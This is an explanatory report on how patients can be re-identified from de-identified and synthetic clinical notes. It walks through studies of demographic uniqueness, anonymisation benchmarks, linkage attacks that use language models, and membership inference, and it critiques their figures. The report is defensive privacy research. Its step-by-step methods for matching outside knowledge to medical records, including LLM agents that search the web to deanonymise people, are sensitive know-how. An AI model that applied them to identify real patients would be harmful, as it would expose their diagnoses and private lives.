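Under both US and European law, whether a description identifies a patient depends largely on how many people fit it. "A woman in her fifties" fits millions of people, while "the only veterinary surgeon in the valley" fits one. Most descriptions fall in between, and multiplying the population by the share of people with each trait gives a first estimate of how many people fit.

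### Counting the people who fit

For example, a note from a region of one million people might describe a woman in her fifties who is a vet and has a rare disease. The shares below are round numbers for illustration.

| Fact | Share of people | Expected number who fit so far |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the region | – | 1,000,000 |
| Woman | 1 in 2 | 500,000 |
| In her fifties | 1 in 8 | 62,500 |
| Vet | 1 in 2,500 | 25 |
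| Has the disease | 1 in 2,000 | 0.0125 |

Safe Harbor generally lets a hospital leave all four personal facts in the note.

An expected number of 0.0125 means that about one region in eighty would contain such a woman. If the note describes a real patient, this region contains her, and the chance that anyone else there also fits is about 1.2%. Someone who finds a woman matching all four facts has therefore almost certainly found the patient. If the note left out the disease, about 25 women would fit, and a guess would be right about one time in 25.

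The multiplication assumes that the facts are unrelated, so the estimate can be too low or too high if they are related. If people catch the disease from livestock, vets will have it more often than their neighbours. If one vet in 50 had it, the expected number would be 0.5, forty times higher, and the note would reveal less than it seemed to. But if few women trained as vets thirty years ago, the region may have only eight female vets in their fifties, and the note would reveal more.

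National figures can underestimate or overestimate how many people in a ZIP code (US postcode) share a patient's age group. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) gives examples of both from US census data. In the ZIP code of the state university at Stony Brook, New York, 4,666 of the 5,418 residents were aged 19 to 24, while the national share of that age group would predict about 490. In a Chicago ZIP code that consisted mainly of a retirement community, fewer than 12 residents were under 65, so a middle-aged person there shared their age group with far fewer people than national figures would suggest.

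### Birth date, sex and ZIP code

In the 1990s, many US states distributed or sold hospital discharge data without names, often with each patient's birth date, sex and ZIP code. Sweeney paid twenty dollars for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the same three facts alongside names and addresses. In 1997 she used those facts to pick out the hospital records of William Weld, a governor of Massachusetts (American Scientist, 2014).

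Sweeney used the 1990 census to estimate how many other Americans were exposed in this way. She compared the number of people in each age band and ZIP code with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. A ten-year band has 7,300 combinations (365 days × 10 years × 2 sexes). If no more than 7,300 people of that age lived in the ZIP code, she counted all of them as likely to be unique. By this rule, birth date, sex and ZIP code singled out 87% of the population. The figure was 53% with town instead of ZIP code, and 18% with county.

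The rule overcounts the people who have a unique combination, because some people share one. If 7,300 people's birthdays fell at random across 7,300 possible combinations, only about 37% of the people would have a combination to themselves.

Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, used a better counting method than Sweeney. For each ZIP code, the 2000 census gave the number of people of each sex and single year of age. Golle assumed that births fall evenly across the year. If *n* people share a sex, birth year and ZIP code, the expected number who share a birthday with no one else in that group is then *n* × (364/365)^(*n*−1). Added up across all groups, this came to 63% of the population in 2000. The same calculation gave 61% for 1990. Golle could not explain the gap with Sweeney's 87% and suspected that the coarser ZIP code tables from 1990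 played a part. The difference in counting methods probably accounts for much of it.

Golle also found that using only the year of birth, instead of the full date, cuts the share of people who are unique from 63% to 0.2%. Among people under 50, 90% belong to a group of at least 40 who share their sex, ZIP code and birth year. Safe Harbor's rule that dates must be reduced to the year is therefore a strong defence against this kind of matching. But a clinical note contains many facts that no voter list has, and the rule leaves most of them in the note.

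### Whether a match is the right person

Some statisticians objected that released data nearly always covers only part of a population, so a matching record may belong to someone else. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) illustrates this with an insurer that publishes the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 Californian customers. An employer finds one record with an employee's birth date, sex, ZIP code and breast cancer diagnosis. The insurer replies that the record could belong to one of the other 99,000 customers.

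Their answer is to calculate how likely that is. Let *p* be the chance that a random person has a given combination of facts, and *n* the size of the population. If one person has the combination, the chance that nobody else does is

uniqueness = (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1).

Someone who finds a match but cannot rule out others who fit may still guess correctly, so the chance of having the right person is a little higher. Rocher and colleagues call it correctness, and their formula simplifies to

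correctness = (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*) / (*np*).

For the vet with the rare disease, *np* is 0.0125, so uniqueness is 98.8% and correctness 99.4%.

The researchers estimated *p* with a statistical model that does not assume the attributes are independent. It learns from a sample how common each value is and how strongly each pair of attributes is associated. They tested it on 210 populations from census and survey data. When a model trained on a 1% sample put someone's chance of being unique above 95%, it was wrong about 7% of the time on average.

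They also reexamined Sweeney's match of Governor Weld. The combination of his birth date, sex and ZIP code had a 58% chance of being unique, which gave her match a 77% chance of being correct. If the hospital data had also included his number of children (five), the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%.

"Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models" is best known for its figure that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans. The figure is based on an estimate for Massachusetts, and an attacker would need to know all 15 attributes. Still, the Weld example shows how much one more ordinary fact can help identify someone, and a discharge summary may contain dozens of such facts.

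### RAT-Bench: twelve tools for removing identifiers

*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the correctness formula to test software that anonymises text. Earlier tests mostly measured recall, the share of identifiers that a tool removes. *RAT-Bench* measures how likely an attacker is to find the right person from what remains.

The team began with real demographic records from a US census survey and nine indirect identifiers: state, sex, date of birth, race, marital status, education, employment status, occupation and citizenship. The survey gives ages, so they made up the day and month of birth. For each text, they picked five of the nine identifiers at random, then chose a person whose five values gave a correctness above 90%. They added one invented direct identifier, such as a name, phone number or address. They took the addresses from restaurants to avoid using anyone's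 home.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, then turned each profile into a conversation, which could be a medical appointment, a chat with an AI system or an online meeting. It wrote three versions for each of 100 profiles. One stated the facts plainly ("I am divorced"), and another stated them in unusual forms, such as a phone number broken up by hesitations. The third only implied the indirect identifiers, for example by mentioning that things changed after "Amy and I split up".

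After a tool had anonymised a text, GPT-4.1 played the attacker and guessed each fact about the person. If it guessed the direct identifier correctly, the researchers set the re-identification risk at 100%. Otherwise, they took the indirect identifiers it had guessed correctly and calculated the probability that someone in the US population who matched them was the right person. They counted a person as re-identified if this probability was above 20%, which is roughly the risk for someone who can't be told apart from four others.

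The table shows the percentage of people re-identified after each tool had done its work. The first row is the text before any anonymisation.

| Tool | Stated plainly | Unusual form | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 98 | 32 |
| Azure | 22 | 33 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1, Anthropic's prompt | 26 | 58 | 19 |
| Llama, Rescriber prompt | 36 | 63 | 25 |
| Llama, Anthropic's prompt | 37 | 72 | 21 |
| Scrubadub | 37 | 89 | 29 |
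| Textwash | 39 | 55 | 32 |
| Presidio | 41 | 77 | 30 |
| UniNER | 41 | 81 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1, Rescriber prompt | 45 | 76 | 30 |
| Gemini, Anthropic's prompt | 48 | 64 | 33 |
| GliNER | 67 | 71 | 28 |

The twelfth tool, TEM, replaces words with randomly chosen similar ones, and left 88% of people re-identifiable on average across the first two versions. Azure did best partly because it deleted a lot of text, including harmless words such as "patient" and "two weeks". Small differences between tools mean little with only 100 profiles. For example, masking words can hardly add facts, yet UniNER's 37% for implied facts is higher than the figure for untouched text.

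When the text stated facts plainly, the tools usually caught the direct identifier, and most of the remaining risk came from the indirect ones. The tools often removed dates of birth, and some removed plainly stated races and home states, but they seldom removed more than a fifth of the other indirect identifiers. In one sentence about a job, Azure masked "work" and "worker" but left "gaming services" between them. Llama deleted "husband" from a sentence about his death two winters earlier, but a reader could still tell that the speaker had been widowed.

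These percentages do not estimate how many real patients an attacker could find, because the team deliberately chose people with rare combinations. The scoring also discards the attacker's wrong guesses before calculating the risk, and a real attacker would not know which ones to discard. On the other hand, none of the nine indirect identifiers is medical, so a rare disease or an unusual accident in the text adds nothing to the calculated risk.

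### Why high recall can leave high risk

Suppose a note about the vet with the rare disease contains eight identifiers: her name, phone number, street address, email address, sex, age, occupation and disease. One tool removes the first six, for a recall of 75%. An expected 0.2 people in the region fit the two that remain, so a match would still be correct about 91% of the time. Another tool removes the first four and her occupation, but leaves her sex, age and disease. Its recall is only 63%, yet about 31 people fit what remains. Recall counts each identifier equally, but removing her sex doubles the number of people who fit, whereas removing her occupation multiplies it by 2,500.

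A better tool would concentrate on the rare facts, but it would need a way to find them. Krčo and colleagues tested a method in which one language model guesses personal facts from the text and another rewrites the passages that revealed them, over several rounds. The method cut re-identification to 2% for plainly stated facts when it was given the exact list of facts in the benchmark, but a hospital cannot write such a list for ten thousand notes it has not read. The rate was 44% with five identifiers chosen at random from the benchmark's nine indirect and six direct ones, and 56% with Presidio's general-purpose list.

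The risk of re-identification was lowest when the prompt asked GPT-4.1 for a summary of at most two sentences without personal details. It fell to 4% or less in every version, presumably because two sentences leave little room for personal facts, though they also leave little room for a medical history.

Even after careful deletion, a person can still be identified from words that few people would think to remove. Morris, Chiu and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Text Deidentification*, trained a model to match the opening text of Wikipedia biographies to the fact boxes of 728,321 people. After they removed the names of people, places and organisations, the model still found the right person for 80% of the biographies. They then removed every word that also appeared in the person's fact box, and the model still found 32%. A conventional word-matching search found 4% in the first test and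 none in the second. Patients do not have public fact boxes, so this attack would be much harder to carry out on hospital records.

### Indirect identifiers in admission notes

Baroud, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *DP-IPI*, looked for such words in real hospital notes. They used an earlier set of 100 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, the de-identified intensive-care database, in which annotators had marked about 6,200 indirect identifiers, or some 62 per summary. The annotators sorted them into nine categories:

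- appearance
- family
- circumstances
- healthcare facilities and staff
- socioeconomic and criminal history
- relative time, such as "right after the parade"
- details about a direct identifier
- hobbies and lifestyle
- other

The vet's dead husband and unaware sons belong in the family category, her job in socioeconomic history, and the fire in circumstances. Her drinking probably counts as lifestyle.

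Baroud and colleagues trained a detector to find these passages. It found 94% of the indirect identifiers in the test set, but two thirds of those were expressions of time. It found only 37% of the 30 passages about circumstances, and it was wrong about four out of five passages that it labeled as circumstances. The detector would therefore be more likely to miss a detail like the fire than any other kind, except details about a direct identifier, of which the test set had only four.

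DP-IPI replaces each word in the passages it detects with a substitute chosen partly at random, and leaves the rest of the note unchanged. The random choice satisfies a form of differential privacy, but the guarantee covers each replaced word, not the patient.

To test the system, the team simulated an attacker who knows something about each patient's life and wants to find that patient's note. A language model used each original admission note to write a biography of 50 to 100 words, which covered details such as work, family, habits and accidents but left out routine medical information. The team trained a second model to recognise patients from these biographies. They then rewrote 50 of the notes with DP-IPI, had the language model write new biographies from the rewritten notes, and checked whether the second model could still identify the patients.

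Before the rewriting, the matching system picked the right patient from 50 candidates 99.6% of the time and from 500 candidates 99.3% of the time. DP-IPI's strictest setting cut these rates to 26% and 8%, respectively. Random guessing would give 2% and 0.2%. The notes remained useful, since software that predicted patients' procedures from them scored almost the same as before (an AUC of 0.80). A method that rewrote every word cut the matching rate to 4% or less, but the procedure score fell to 0.56, close to chance. Another method, which rewrote whole notes, changed "methadone" to "meth" in the paper's example.

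The 99% figures are a poor guide to how often a real attacker would succeed, because the attacker's knowledge came from the same notes it was trying to match. A neighbour or a journalist would know different facts and get some of them wrong. The drop is more informative, because the notes had no names, so the model must have matched patients by other details, and replacing the indirect identifiers removed most of its success. But the drop may overstate the protection, since the team did not train the attacker on rewritten notes, and a real attacker could learn to allow for the substitutions.

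These were real notes, so the results apply to synthetic text only where a generator reproduces the same details. Belkadi and colleagues' system did this with one heart patient's transplant evaluation.

### Copied passages and scrambled details

In a Dutch study, Libbi and colleagues (2021) looked for this problem in synthetic notes. They used records from 39 organisations that care for elderly people, people with disabilities and people with mental illness, according to *Generative AI for Synthetic Data Across Multiple Medical Modalities* (2024). They trained two language models, one of them based on GPT-2, and asked people to judge whether the riskiest synthetic documents contained sensitive information. Because these documents were selected for risk, the findings show how bad a leak can be but can't be used to estimate how common leaks are.

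The long copied passages that Alshaikhdeeb and colleagues found are dangerous because they keep a patient's facts together. If one person in 100 takes each of three drugs, multiplying the rates gives one in a million who takes all three. But doctors prescribe some drugs together, so the real figure might be one in 500, and a list of drugs may be much less identifying than it looks. A list of drugs for three unrelated conditions could still match only one patient. The researchers also report that some synthetic text continued the original where it left off, which can reveal sensitive information.

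The phrase "widely reported in the press" fits thousands of accidents, so it hardly narrows down the patient. But a reader who finds the newspaper report can use it to confirm other details in the note and learn the patient's name.

Libbi and colleagues saw a natural protection in mixed-up details, but it depends on which details change. If the model moves the riding-school fire into a plumber's note, the vet's neighbours have little reason to think of her. But if it makes her a man of 61 and keeps the vet, the horses and the valley, the neighbours will assume the sex and age are mistakes. The protection also weakens if the same story appears in several synthetic notes, because a reader can compare them and see which details stay the same.

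According to the 2024 review, the Dutch study argues that synthetic text need not be realistic to be useful for training software, so developers can put privacy first. That would allow much heavier scrambling, at least when no clinician has to read the result. The review also calls for a mathematical guarantee such as differential privacy, because accidental scrambling protects only some patients.

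### When the patient may not exist

Sweeney, Golle, and Rocher and colleagues all studied data about real people. The main objection to applying their results to synthetic text is that a synthetic note may describe nobody, and if it fits someone, that may be a coincidence. This is a good objection, because correctness in Rocher and colleagues' work is the chance of finding the right person *given* that the record belongs to someone. If only one synthetic note in a hundred takes its rare combination from a real patient, the 99.4% for the vet with the rare disease falls to about 1%.

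A rare combination of facts in a synthetic note can expose a patient only if it came from her source record. It must also be unique, or nearly so, in the population the attacker has to search. A combination that appears in only one of ten thousand notes does little to identify her if five people in the region fit it. The attacker also needs some reason to believe that the combination came from a real record.

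A match can itself give an attacker some reason to believe that a note describes a real patient. For example, a model might write 10,000 synthetic notes, each with a combination of facts as rare as the vet's job, age, sex and disease. If it copied 100 of the combinations from real patients in the region and invented the other 9,900, an attacker who searched a complete register of everyone's job and illnesses would find the 100 real patients, plus about 123 people whom the invented notes fit by luck. The attacker could ignore the remaining notes, which fit nobody. A match therefore raises the chance that a note's combination came from a real patient from 1% to about 45%.

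This does not work with common combinations. If the notes left out the disease, each would fit about 25 women, whether or not the model had copied it. The attacker would learn nothing from a match, and would be right about once in 2,500 attempts when picking one of the 25.

The 1% copying rate is made up, and hospitals need held-out records to measure the real one. No one has such a complete register, but the vet's neighbour doesn't need one because she remembers the job, the burns and the horses. An invented note is very unlikely to get all three right by chance, so she has good reason to believe the part about the drinking.

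A less careful reader might believe a note that matched the vet only by coincidence. That would damage her reputation, even though a test for leaks from her record would correctly find none.

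## Linking outside knowledge to sanitised and synthetic medical records

The vet's neighbour recognises her because she remembers the fire and the burns. A stranger who had only heard the story could search a released dataset for it, and software can now do that search even when the story and the note share few words. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) built such an attack in *A False Sense of Privacy* and ran it on synthetic text and on sanitised text, which is real text that a program has cleaned or rewritten to protect privacy.

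### From three known facts to a whole record

The attacker has the released dataset and knows three facts about one person. The facts are paraphrases of what the original record says, so a search for exact words would often miss them. The test has four steps:

1. Software splits each record into single claims, such as "the patient has burns on both hands".
2. For each of the three known facts, a retrieval program finds the closest match in the released data and notes which record it belongs to.
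3. Each fact counts as one vote, and the attack picks the record with the most votes.
4. A language model compares the chosen record with the person's original record and scores how much of the original it reveals.

A real attacker would stop after the third step. The fourth needs the original record, and the researchers use it to measure the damage.

The score is a distance. It is 0 if the chosen record reveals everything in the original and 1 if it reveals nothing. The privacy score for the whole dataset is the average distance over everyone the attack targets:

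privacy = (1/*N*) × Σ *d*(*xᵢ*, *L*(*aᵢ*, *Y*))

Here *N* is the number of people, *xᵢ* is one person's original record, *aᵢ* is the set of three facts the attacker knows about that person, and *Y* is the released dataset. *L*(*aᵢ*, *Y*) is the record the attack picks, and *d* is the distance between that record and the original. A higher score means better privacy.

Suppose the attacker has heard that a woman looks after animals for a living, that she hurt her hands, and that there was a fire at the stables. Synthetic record 12 describes a veterinary nurse in her fifties with burned hands and alcohol dependence, who has drunk heavily since a bereavement. Record 40 describes a groom who breathed in smoke in a stable fire. The first two facts match record 12 best and the third matches record 40, so record 12 wins by two votes to one. The scoring model then goes through the claims in the woman's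 original record that the attacker did not already know.

| Claim in the vet's record | What record 12 contains | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| She is in her fifties | The same | 0 |
| She went back in for the horses | Nothing | 1 |
| She has alcohol dependence | The same | 0 |
| She drinks a bottle of wine a day | Heavy drinking | 0.5 |
| It began when her husband died | A bereavement | 0.5 |
| Her sons do not know | Nothing | 1 |

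The vet's average is 0.5. If the attack also targeted two other people, with distances of 0.1 and 0.9, the dataset's score would also be 0.5.

The vet's score would be the same whether the model took the drinking from her record or generated a fictional veterinary nurse who drinks.

### Results on exam cases and chatbot conversations

The medical half of the study uses MedQA, a collection of questions from medical licensing exams. Many of the questions open with a short description of a patient. The last column of the table is 1 minus the distance, which Xin and colleagues interpret as the share of information that the release fails to protect.

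| What the attacker searched | Semantic distance | Share revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched text | 0.15 | 85% |
| Text after Azure's PII tool | 0.26 | 74% |
| Text after iterative anonymisation | 0.53 | 47% |
| Synthetic text without differential privacy | 0.52 | 48% |

Azure's tool is the Microsoft product that did best in *RAT-Bench*, and iterative anonymisation works much like the multi-round guess-and-rewrite method tested there. The synthetic text came from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that the researchers trained on the private records. (They also trained a version with differential privacy, which leaked less but produced less useful text.)

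An attacker who knew three facts chosen at random found the right record 92% of the time in untouched text and 79% of the time after Azure's tool had cleaned it. Removing the listed identifiers therefore stopped about one in seven of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

Xin and colleagues also scored the same releases by word overlap, the more traditional measure, and the data looked safer. The vet example shows why. "About a bottle of wine a day since her husband died" and "widow, drinks heavily every evening" have no words in common, so the second would score as fully private, even though a neighbour would learn almost as much from it as from the first. Word overlap is a reasonable way to find copied passages, but a model that paraphrases its source records can leak a great deal without raising the score.

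The other half of the study uses WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and an AI chatbot. WildChat isn't medical, but real users wrote their side of the conversations, so it avoids one weakness of exam questions. Xin and colleagues conclude from both datasets that tools for removing identifiers work only at the surface of the text.

### How far the MedQA scores apply to patients

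The 92% and 79% are the most reliable figures in the study. Each set of facts came from one record, so the team could check whether the attack had found that record, and random guessing would rarely succeed in a large dataset. The comparison also doesn't depend much on how good Azure's tool is, because exam questions seldom name their patients and the attack matches records on symptoms, habits and circumstances that an identifier scan isn't designed to flag.

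But the attacker's job is probably easier with MedQA than with a hospital's notes. Exam writers make each case different and include the details that point to the answer. A hospital may have hundreds of nearly interchangeable notes about chest pain, so three facts from one would fit many others.

As in Baroud and colleagues' test, the attacker also takes the facts from the record itself, so they are always true and always appear in it. The success rate for ordinary patients is therefore probably well below 79%. The chance of finding the vet's note may not be that low, because "vet", "burned hands" and "riding-school fire" would pick it out in almost any collection.

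The distances are harder to interpret than the match rates. Untouched text should score close to 0 when the attack finds the right record, because that record contains every claim, but it scored 0.15. If the 92% match rate comes from the same setting, wrong matches can explain at most 0.08 of that, because 8% of the matches were wrong and no distance exceeds 1. The remaining 0.07 or more must come from the scoring, for instance from a language model missing claims that are in the record.

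The same arithmetic applies to Azure's tool. The distance rose by 0.11, from 0.15 to 0.26, and the share of wrong matches rose by 13 percentage points. If a wrong record typically has a distance of about 0.8, the extra wrong matches alone would account for about 0.09 of that increase. The tool would then have hidden very little in the records that the attacker found.

A bigger gap is that the study has no control group of people whose records never went into the release, so nobody knows what a harmless match would score. The attack always returns the closest record it can find, so it would return a fairly similar one for these people too. For example, two patients with pancreatitis both have abdominal pain and vomiting, and a claim about vomiting counts as revealed even if it came from a textbook.

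If we knew the control score, we could place each release on a scale from 0%, where it reveals no more than it would about an outsider, to 100%, where it reveals as much as untouched text. The table does this for two made-up control scores.

| Release | If the control score were 0.8 | If the control score were 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| After Azure's PII tool | 83% | 76% |
| Synthetic text | 43% | 18% |

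The figure for Azure's tool hardly changes, but the one for synthetic text falls by more than half and would be zero if the control score were 0.52.

This problem is worse because the researchers prompted GPT-2 with each record's own question and answer, and the answer to an exam question is often the diagnosis. Given the answer "pancreatitis", a model that had never seen the record would also write about abdominal pain and vomiting. Some of the 48% must come from such inferences, and the study can't separate them from details that GPT-2 memorised. A hospital that builds notes from diagnosis codes would have the same difficulty interpreting its own scores. Later studies use held-out records, the usual remedy.

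The distance also treats all claims alike. A normal blood pressure counts as much as a drinking problem, and either counts as a leak if it appears in the release. But hospitals release clinical text so that people can learn from its content, and a release with a distance of 1 would be useless. Privacy depends on whether a reader can attach that content to a person.

Despite these limitations, the study still shows that someone who knows a few details of a distinctive record can often find it after a tool has removed the listed identifiers, and that word overlap understates how much they then learn from it. The estimate that synthetic text reveals about half of its source records is not reliable. But GPT-2's output was close enough to the originals to justify a proper test, which would need real notes, an attacker with imperfect knowledge and a control group.

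### Attackers who do not know the patient's story

In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked real clinical notes, not synthetic ones. They used 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a large hospital system in New York. Their attacker has a database of all the patients and tries to work out who each note is about, without knowing anything about any patient's life in advance.

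The team first ran the notes through Philter, a widely used program for removing identifiers. They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough, insurance type and whether their area was rich or poor, plus the month and year of the note. It predicted sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. For borough, its AUC was 0.78 on the cleaned notes and 0.83 on the originals. Even with only the diagnosis, its AUC was 0.59.

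Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the information about where a patient lives comes from content that hospitals consider safe to share. That seems right for boroughs, but the result may partly depend on the hospital they studied. NYU Langone has three sites, and if a model can identify which site a note came from, that is a good clue to where the patient lives.

In the second stage, the attacker looks up the predicted facts in the database and picks someone at random from the group of people who match. If a prediction is uncertain, the attacker can keep several likely values, which makes the group larger but more likely to include the patient. The chance of success is the chance that the group includes the patient, divided by the size of the group. For example, if a group of 25 people has an 8.5% chance of including the patient, the attacker succeeds 0.34% of the time.

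The best result in the study was 0.34%, about 37 times the 0.0091% baseline from always guessing the most common value of each fact. Among the roughly 17,000 patients in the test set, that is about 58 correct identifications, compared with one or two for the baseline. But the attacker could not tell which 58 answers were correct, so they would not count as successful inferences by the EDPB's standard.

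The attack also needs a database that lists when each patient's notes were written, and hardly anyone outside the hospital has one. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might have data on only part of the patient population. They also argue that 0.34% is conservative, because an attacker could use social media or web searches to narrow down the possible patients. That is plausible if the note describes an unusual event, such as a riding-school fire, but much less so if it describes a routine hernia.

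They then apply the 0.34% to the 278 million people who live in US cities and arrive at more than 800,000 exposed patients. That step doesn't work because the success rate depends on how many people share the same six facts, and each group would be far larger in a database of the whole urban population. If the groups were a hundred times larger, the rate would be a hundred times lower.

German cardiology letters were even harder to link. In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) started with de-identified letters and inserted invented identifiers, so that they knew what a detector should find. They then replaced the names that a combination of 13 detectors found. Their attacker collects the words that appear around each person's name in some documents and uses this profile to recognise the same person in others.

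In ordinary e-mail, before any replacement, the attack ranked the right person first for 72% of queries. After the replacement, it did so for only 0.9%, and a version trained on labelled examples did so for 3.9%. Random guessing would be right for 0.03%.

On the cardiology letters, the attack succeeded for only 2.7% of queries before any names were replaced. After the replacement, the untrained attack identified nobody and the trained one did no better than chance. Maier and colleagues warn that these results "describe the corpus more than the protection". More than half of the people appear in only one letter, so the attacker has no other text to build a profile from, and cardiologists use much the same words about every patient.

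This supports the suspicion that exam cases are easier to tell apart than hospital letters. It doesn't contradict Xin and colleagues, because the attacks use different knowledge. A profile of surrounding words can't single out a patient if every letter mentions chest pain and a stent, but a relative who knows that the patient collapsed at his daughter's wedding can identify him from one letter that mentions it.

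Names that a scan misses still help an attacker, even if names are not the whole problem. When the study's researchers replaced a name in the e-mails only if at least two detectors had flagged it, the number of names left in the text rose from 152 to 1,816, and the success rate of the untrained attack rose from 0.9% to 5.1%.

In another test, a language model was given a passage with one person's name replaced and had to pick the real name from a list of ten, so chance was 10%. On public court judgments, it was right 11% of the time when the replacement was another realistic name and 34% when it was a placeholder, the word "person" in brackets. On the cardiology letters, it was right about 10% of the time with either replacement. According to Maier and colleagues, the model had probably memorised the names from court judgments in its training data. Realistic replacements lowered its accuracy,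 but an attacker can change them to placeholders before querying the model.

Hospital letters are rarely public, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them in this way. It is more likely to have been trained on a local newspaper's report of the fire, and if it was, the attacker might not need to know the story.

### Matching a text to its source

Some attacks try to find the original document behind a released text before identifying the person. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (Lison and Anderson, 2025) describes the simplest of these, in which an attacker searches the original collection for phrases from a de-identified document. A phrase that occurs in only one original identifies that document as the source.

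Their defence first indexes every short sequence of words in the collection to find those that, alone or in combination, occur in fewer than a chosen number of documents. A language model then rewrites those passages until the search no longer leads to the source. In tests on court cases and Wikipedia biographies, the method blocked such searches and kept the meaning of the text.

A hospital could use the same index to check synthetic notes for passages copied from a single source record, including the long ones that Libbi and colleagues found. Outsiders can rarely run this search because they don't have the source records. The rewriting would do little to stop the vet's neighbour or Xin and colleagues' attack, since both rely on meaning, which the method is designed to preserve. For example, "She returned to the burning stables to rescue the animals" shares few phrases with the original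 note but identifies her just as well.

The most similar newer attack on synthetic health data targets tables. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) examines generators that build each synthetic record from one real record (the seed) and its *k* most similar neighbours. The attacker tries to match each synthetic record to its seed. With the Avatar generator and *k* set to 10, the attack correctly matched a third to a half of the synthetic records, depending on the dataset. In the AIDS dataset, a random guess would be right about once in 2,000 times.

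Mixing in more neighbours reduced the risk but didn't remove it. With *k* at 100, the attack on Avatar's version of the AIDS data still succeeded 3.5% of the time, about 70 times the success rate of guessing. Another generator, SMOTE, remained highly vulnerable as *k* increased.

Some methods for producing synthetic notes also start from one record at a time. Belkadi and colleagues rewrote individual letters, and Xin and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with one record's question and answer. Each of their synthetic texts has an obvious source that an attacker could look for. The figures from *Neighborhood Watch* don't apply to a model that learns from ten thousand notes and then writes freely, because its notes don't each start from one record. Such a model can still memorise a record, but an attacker can't assume that every note it writes is based on a particular patient.

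A hospital could also run a linkage attack on its own text before release. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) proposes an audit in which a language model extracts clues from a de-identified case summary and ranks the candidates in a database. The audit then gives a shortlist that contains the true patient with a stated confidence, such as 95%. If the list has only three names, the hospital can withhold the summary or remove more detail.

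The method suits rules that set a numerical limit. Guidance from Ontario's privacy commissioner uses a re-identification risk of 0.09, or about one in eleven, so a hospital following it might require at least 12 names on every shortlist. But a long shortlist shows only that the simulated attacker failed, and a neighbour who was at the fire could still identify the vet immediately.

Synthetic notes pose a more basic problem, because the shortlist is supposed to contain the true patient and an invented note has none. The hospital usually doesn't know which notes are invented. The hospital could adapt the audit by starting from real patients and checking which of them the synthetic notes lead back to, but it would then need a control group again.

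### The search for real cases

In December 2026, searches of preprints and PubMed found no newer linkage attack on synthetic clinical notes. A news search found no case of anyone identifying a named patient from released synthetic notes. These small searches could have missed something, but there is no well-known case of this kind.

Documented attacks on real health data are also rare. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review that found only six published attacks on health data, none of them on clinical text. Researchers carried out most of them to show that re-identification was possible. Only one of the six targeted data that met an existing de-identification standard, and it identified about one person in 7,700.

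Ford and colleagues also know of no reported harm from sharing health data in the UK or from MIMIC-III, which has been available to researchers around the world for years. They conclude that the risk from clinical text is very low if a hospital removes the identifiers and keeps the text in a secure environment, where approved researchers can read it but can't take it away or bring in other data to match it against.

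Several of them help to run or supply such services, including one who works for Akrivia Health, a company that curates patient records for research. They therefore have an interest in the answer, but also practical experience of what goes wrong. Their conclusion depends heavily on the secure environment. They estimate the risk by multiplying three probabilities: that the software misses an identifier, that an attacker recognises it as real, and that the attacker can get hold of the text. If a hospital publishes synthetic notes on the web, the third probability rises to 1.

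The formula also starts from a missed identifier. Ford and colleagues discuss other routes elsewhere in the paper, giving the example of a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift. They point out that an attacker can use details like that on only one person at a time, and that nobody can calculate the overall risk because the details differ in every note. The one-person limit is reassuring about mass re-identification, but less so for the vet, whose neighbour is interested in only one person.

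The lack of known cases is some evidence against large, easy attacks, because if de-identified notes were easy to trace at scale, someone would probably have shown it with MIMIC-III by now. It is hard to say how strong this evidence is, since MIMIC-III users agree not to identify patients and few of them would know anyone in the data. A neighbour who recognises the vet has no reason to publish the discovery, and the vet may never find out.

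Ford and colleagues also cite a US study that found no instance of re-identification or harm among more than 90 million health records leaked or stolen between 2019 and 2021. Most of those records came from hospitals' internal servers or e-mails, not from anonymised research data. Records that still contain names don't need to be re-identified, so the study provides little evidence about text without names.

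The past record may also be a poor guide because outside knowledge is getting easier to collect. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) gave AI agents anonymous online profiles and let them search the web, query databases and compare possible identities without human help. The agents identified some of the people behind the profiles. Years of forum posts contain far more information than one short note about a patient, and the person who wrote them usually has other accounts to compare them with. But an agent that read the vet's note could search the local press for riding-school fires, which until recently required a person with the time and motivation to do it.

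## Membership inference against clinical notes, and the patients most exposed

In membership inference, the attacker usually has the patient's real note already, so the harm depends on what else the source records have in common.

Suppose a hospital made its synthetic notes from every record of the patients in its alcohol programme, and one of those patients was a vet who had also been treated for burns. The discharge summary for her burns would be a source record even if it never mentioned drinking. A business partner who obtained the summary and worked out that it was a source record would learn that she had been in the programme.

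In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) describe a published model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether a cancer immunotherapy will work. Everyone whose record helped to train it has cancer, so learning that a person's record was used reveals their diagnosis. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* that membership can also reveal where someone received care. That matters more for an HIV clinic than for a general hospital.

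### An attack on a diagnosis-coding model

Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *De-identification is not enough*, tested whether removing identifiers prevents membership inference. They trained a classifier on de-identified discharge summaries from MIMIC-III to assign the 50 most common codes from ICD-9, an older version of the ICD. For each summary, the classifier outputs a probability for each code.

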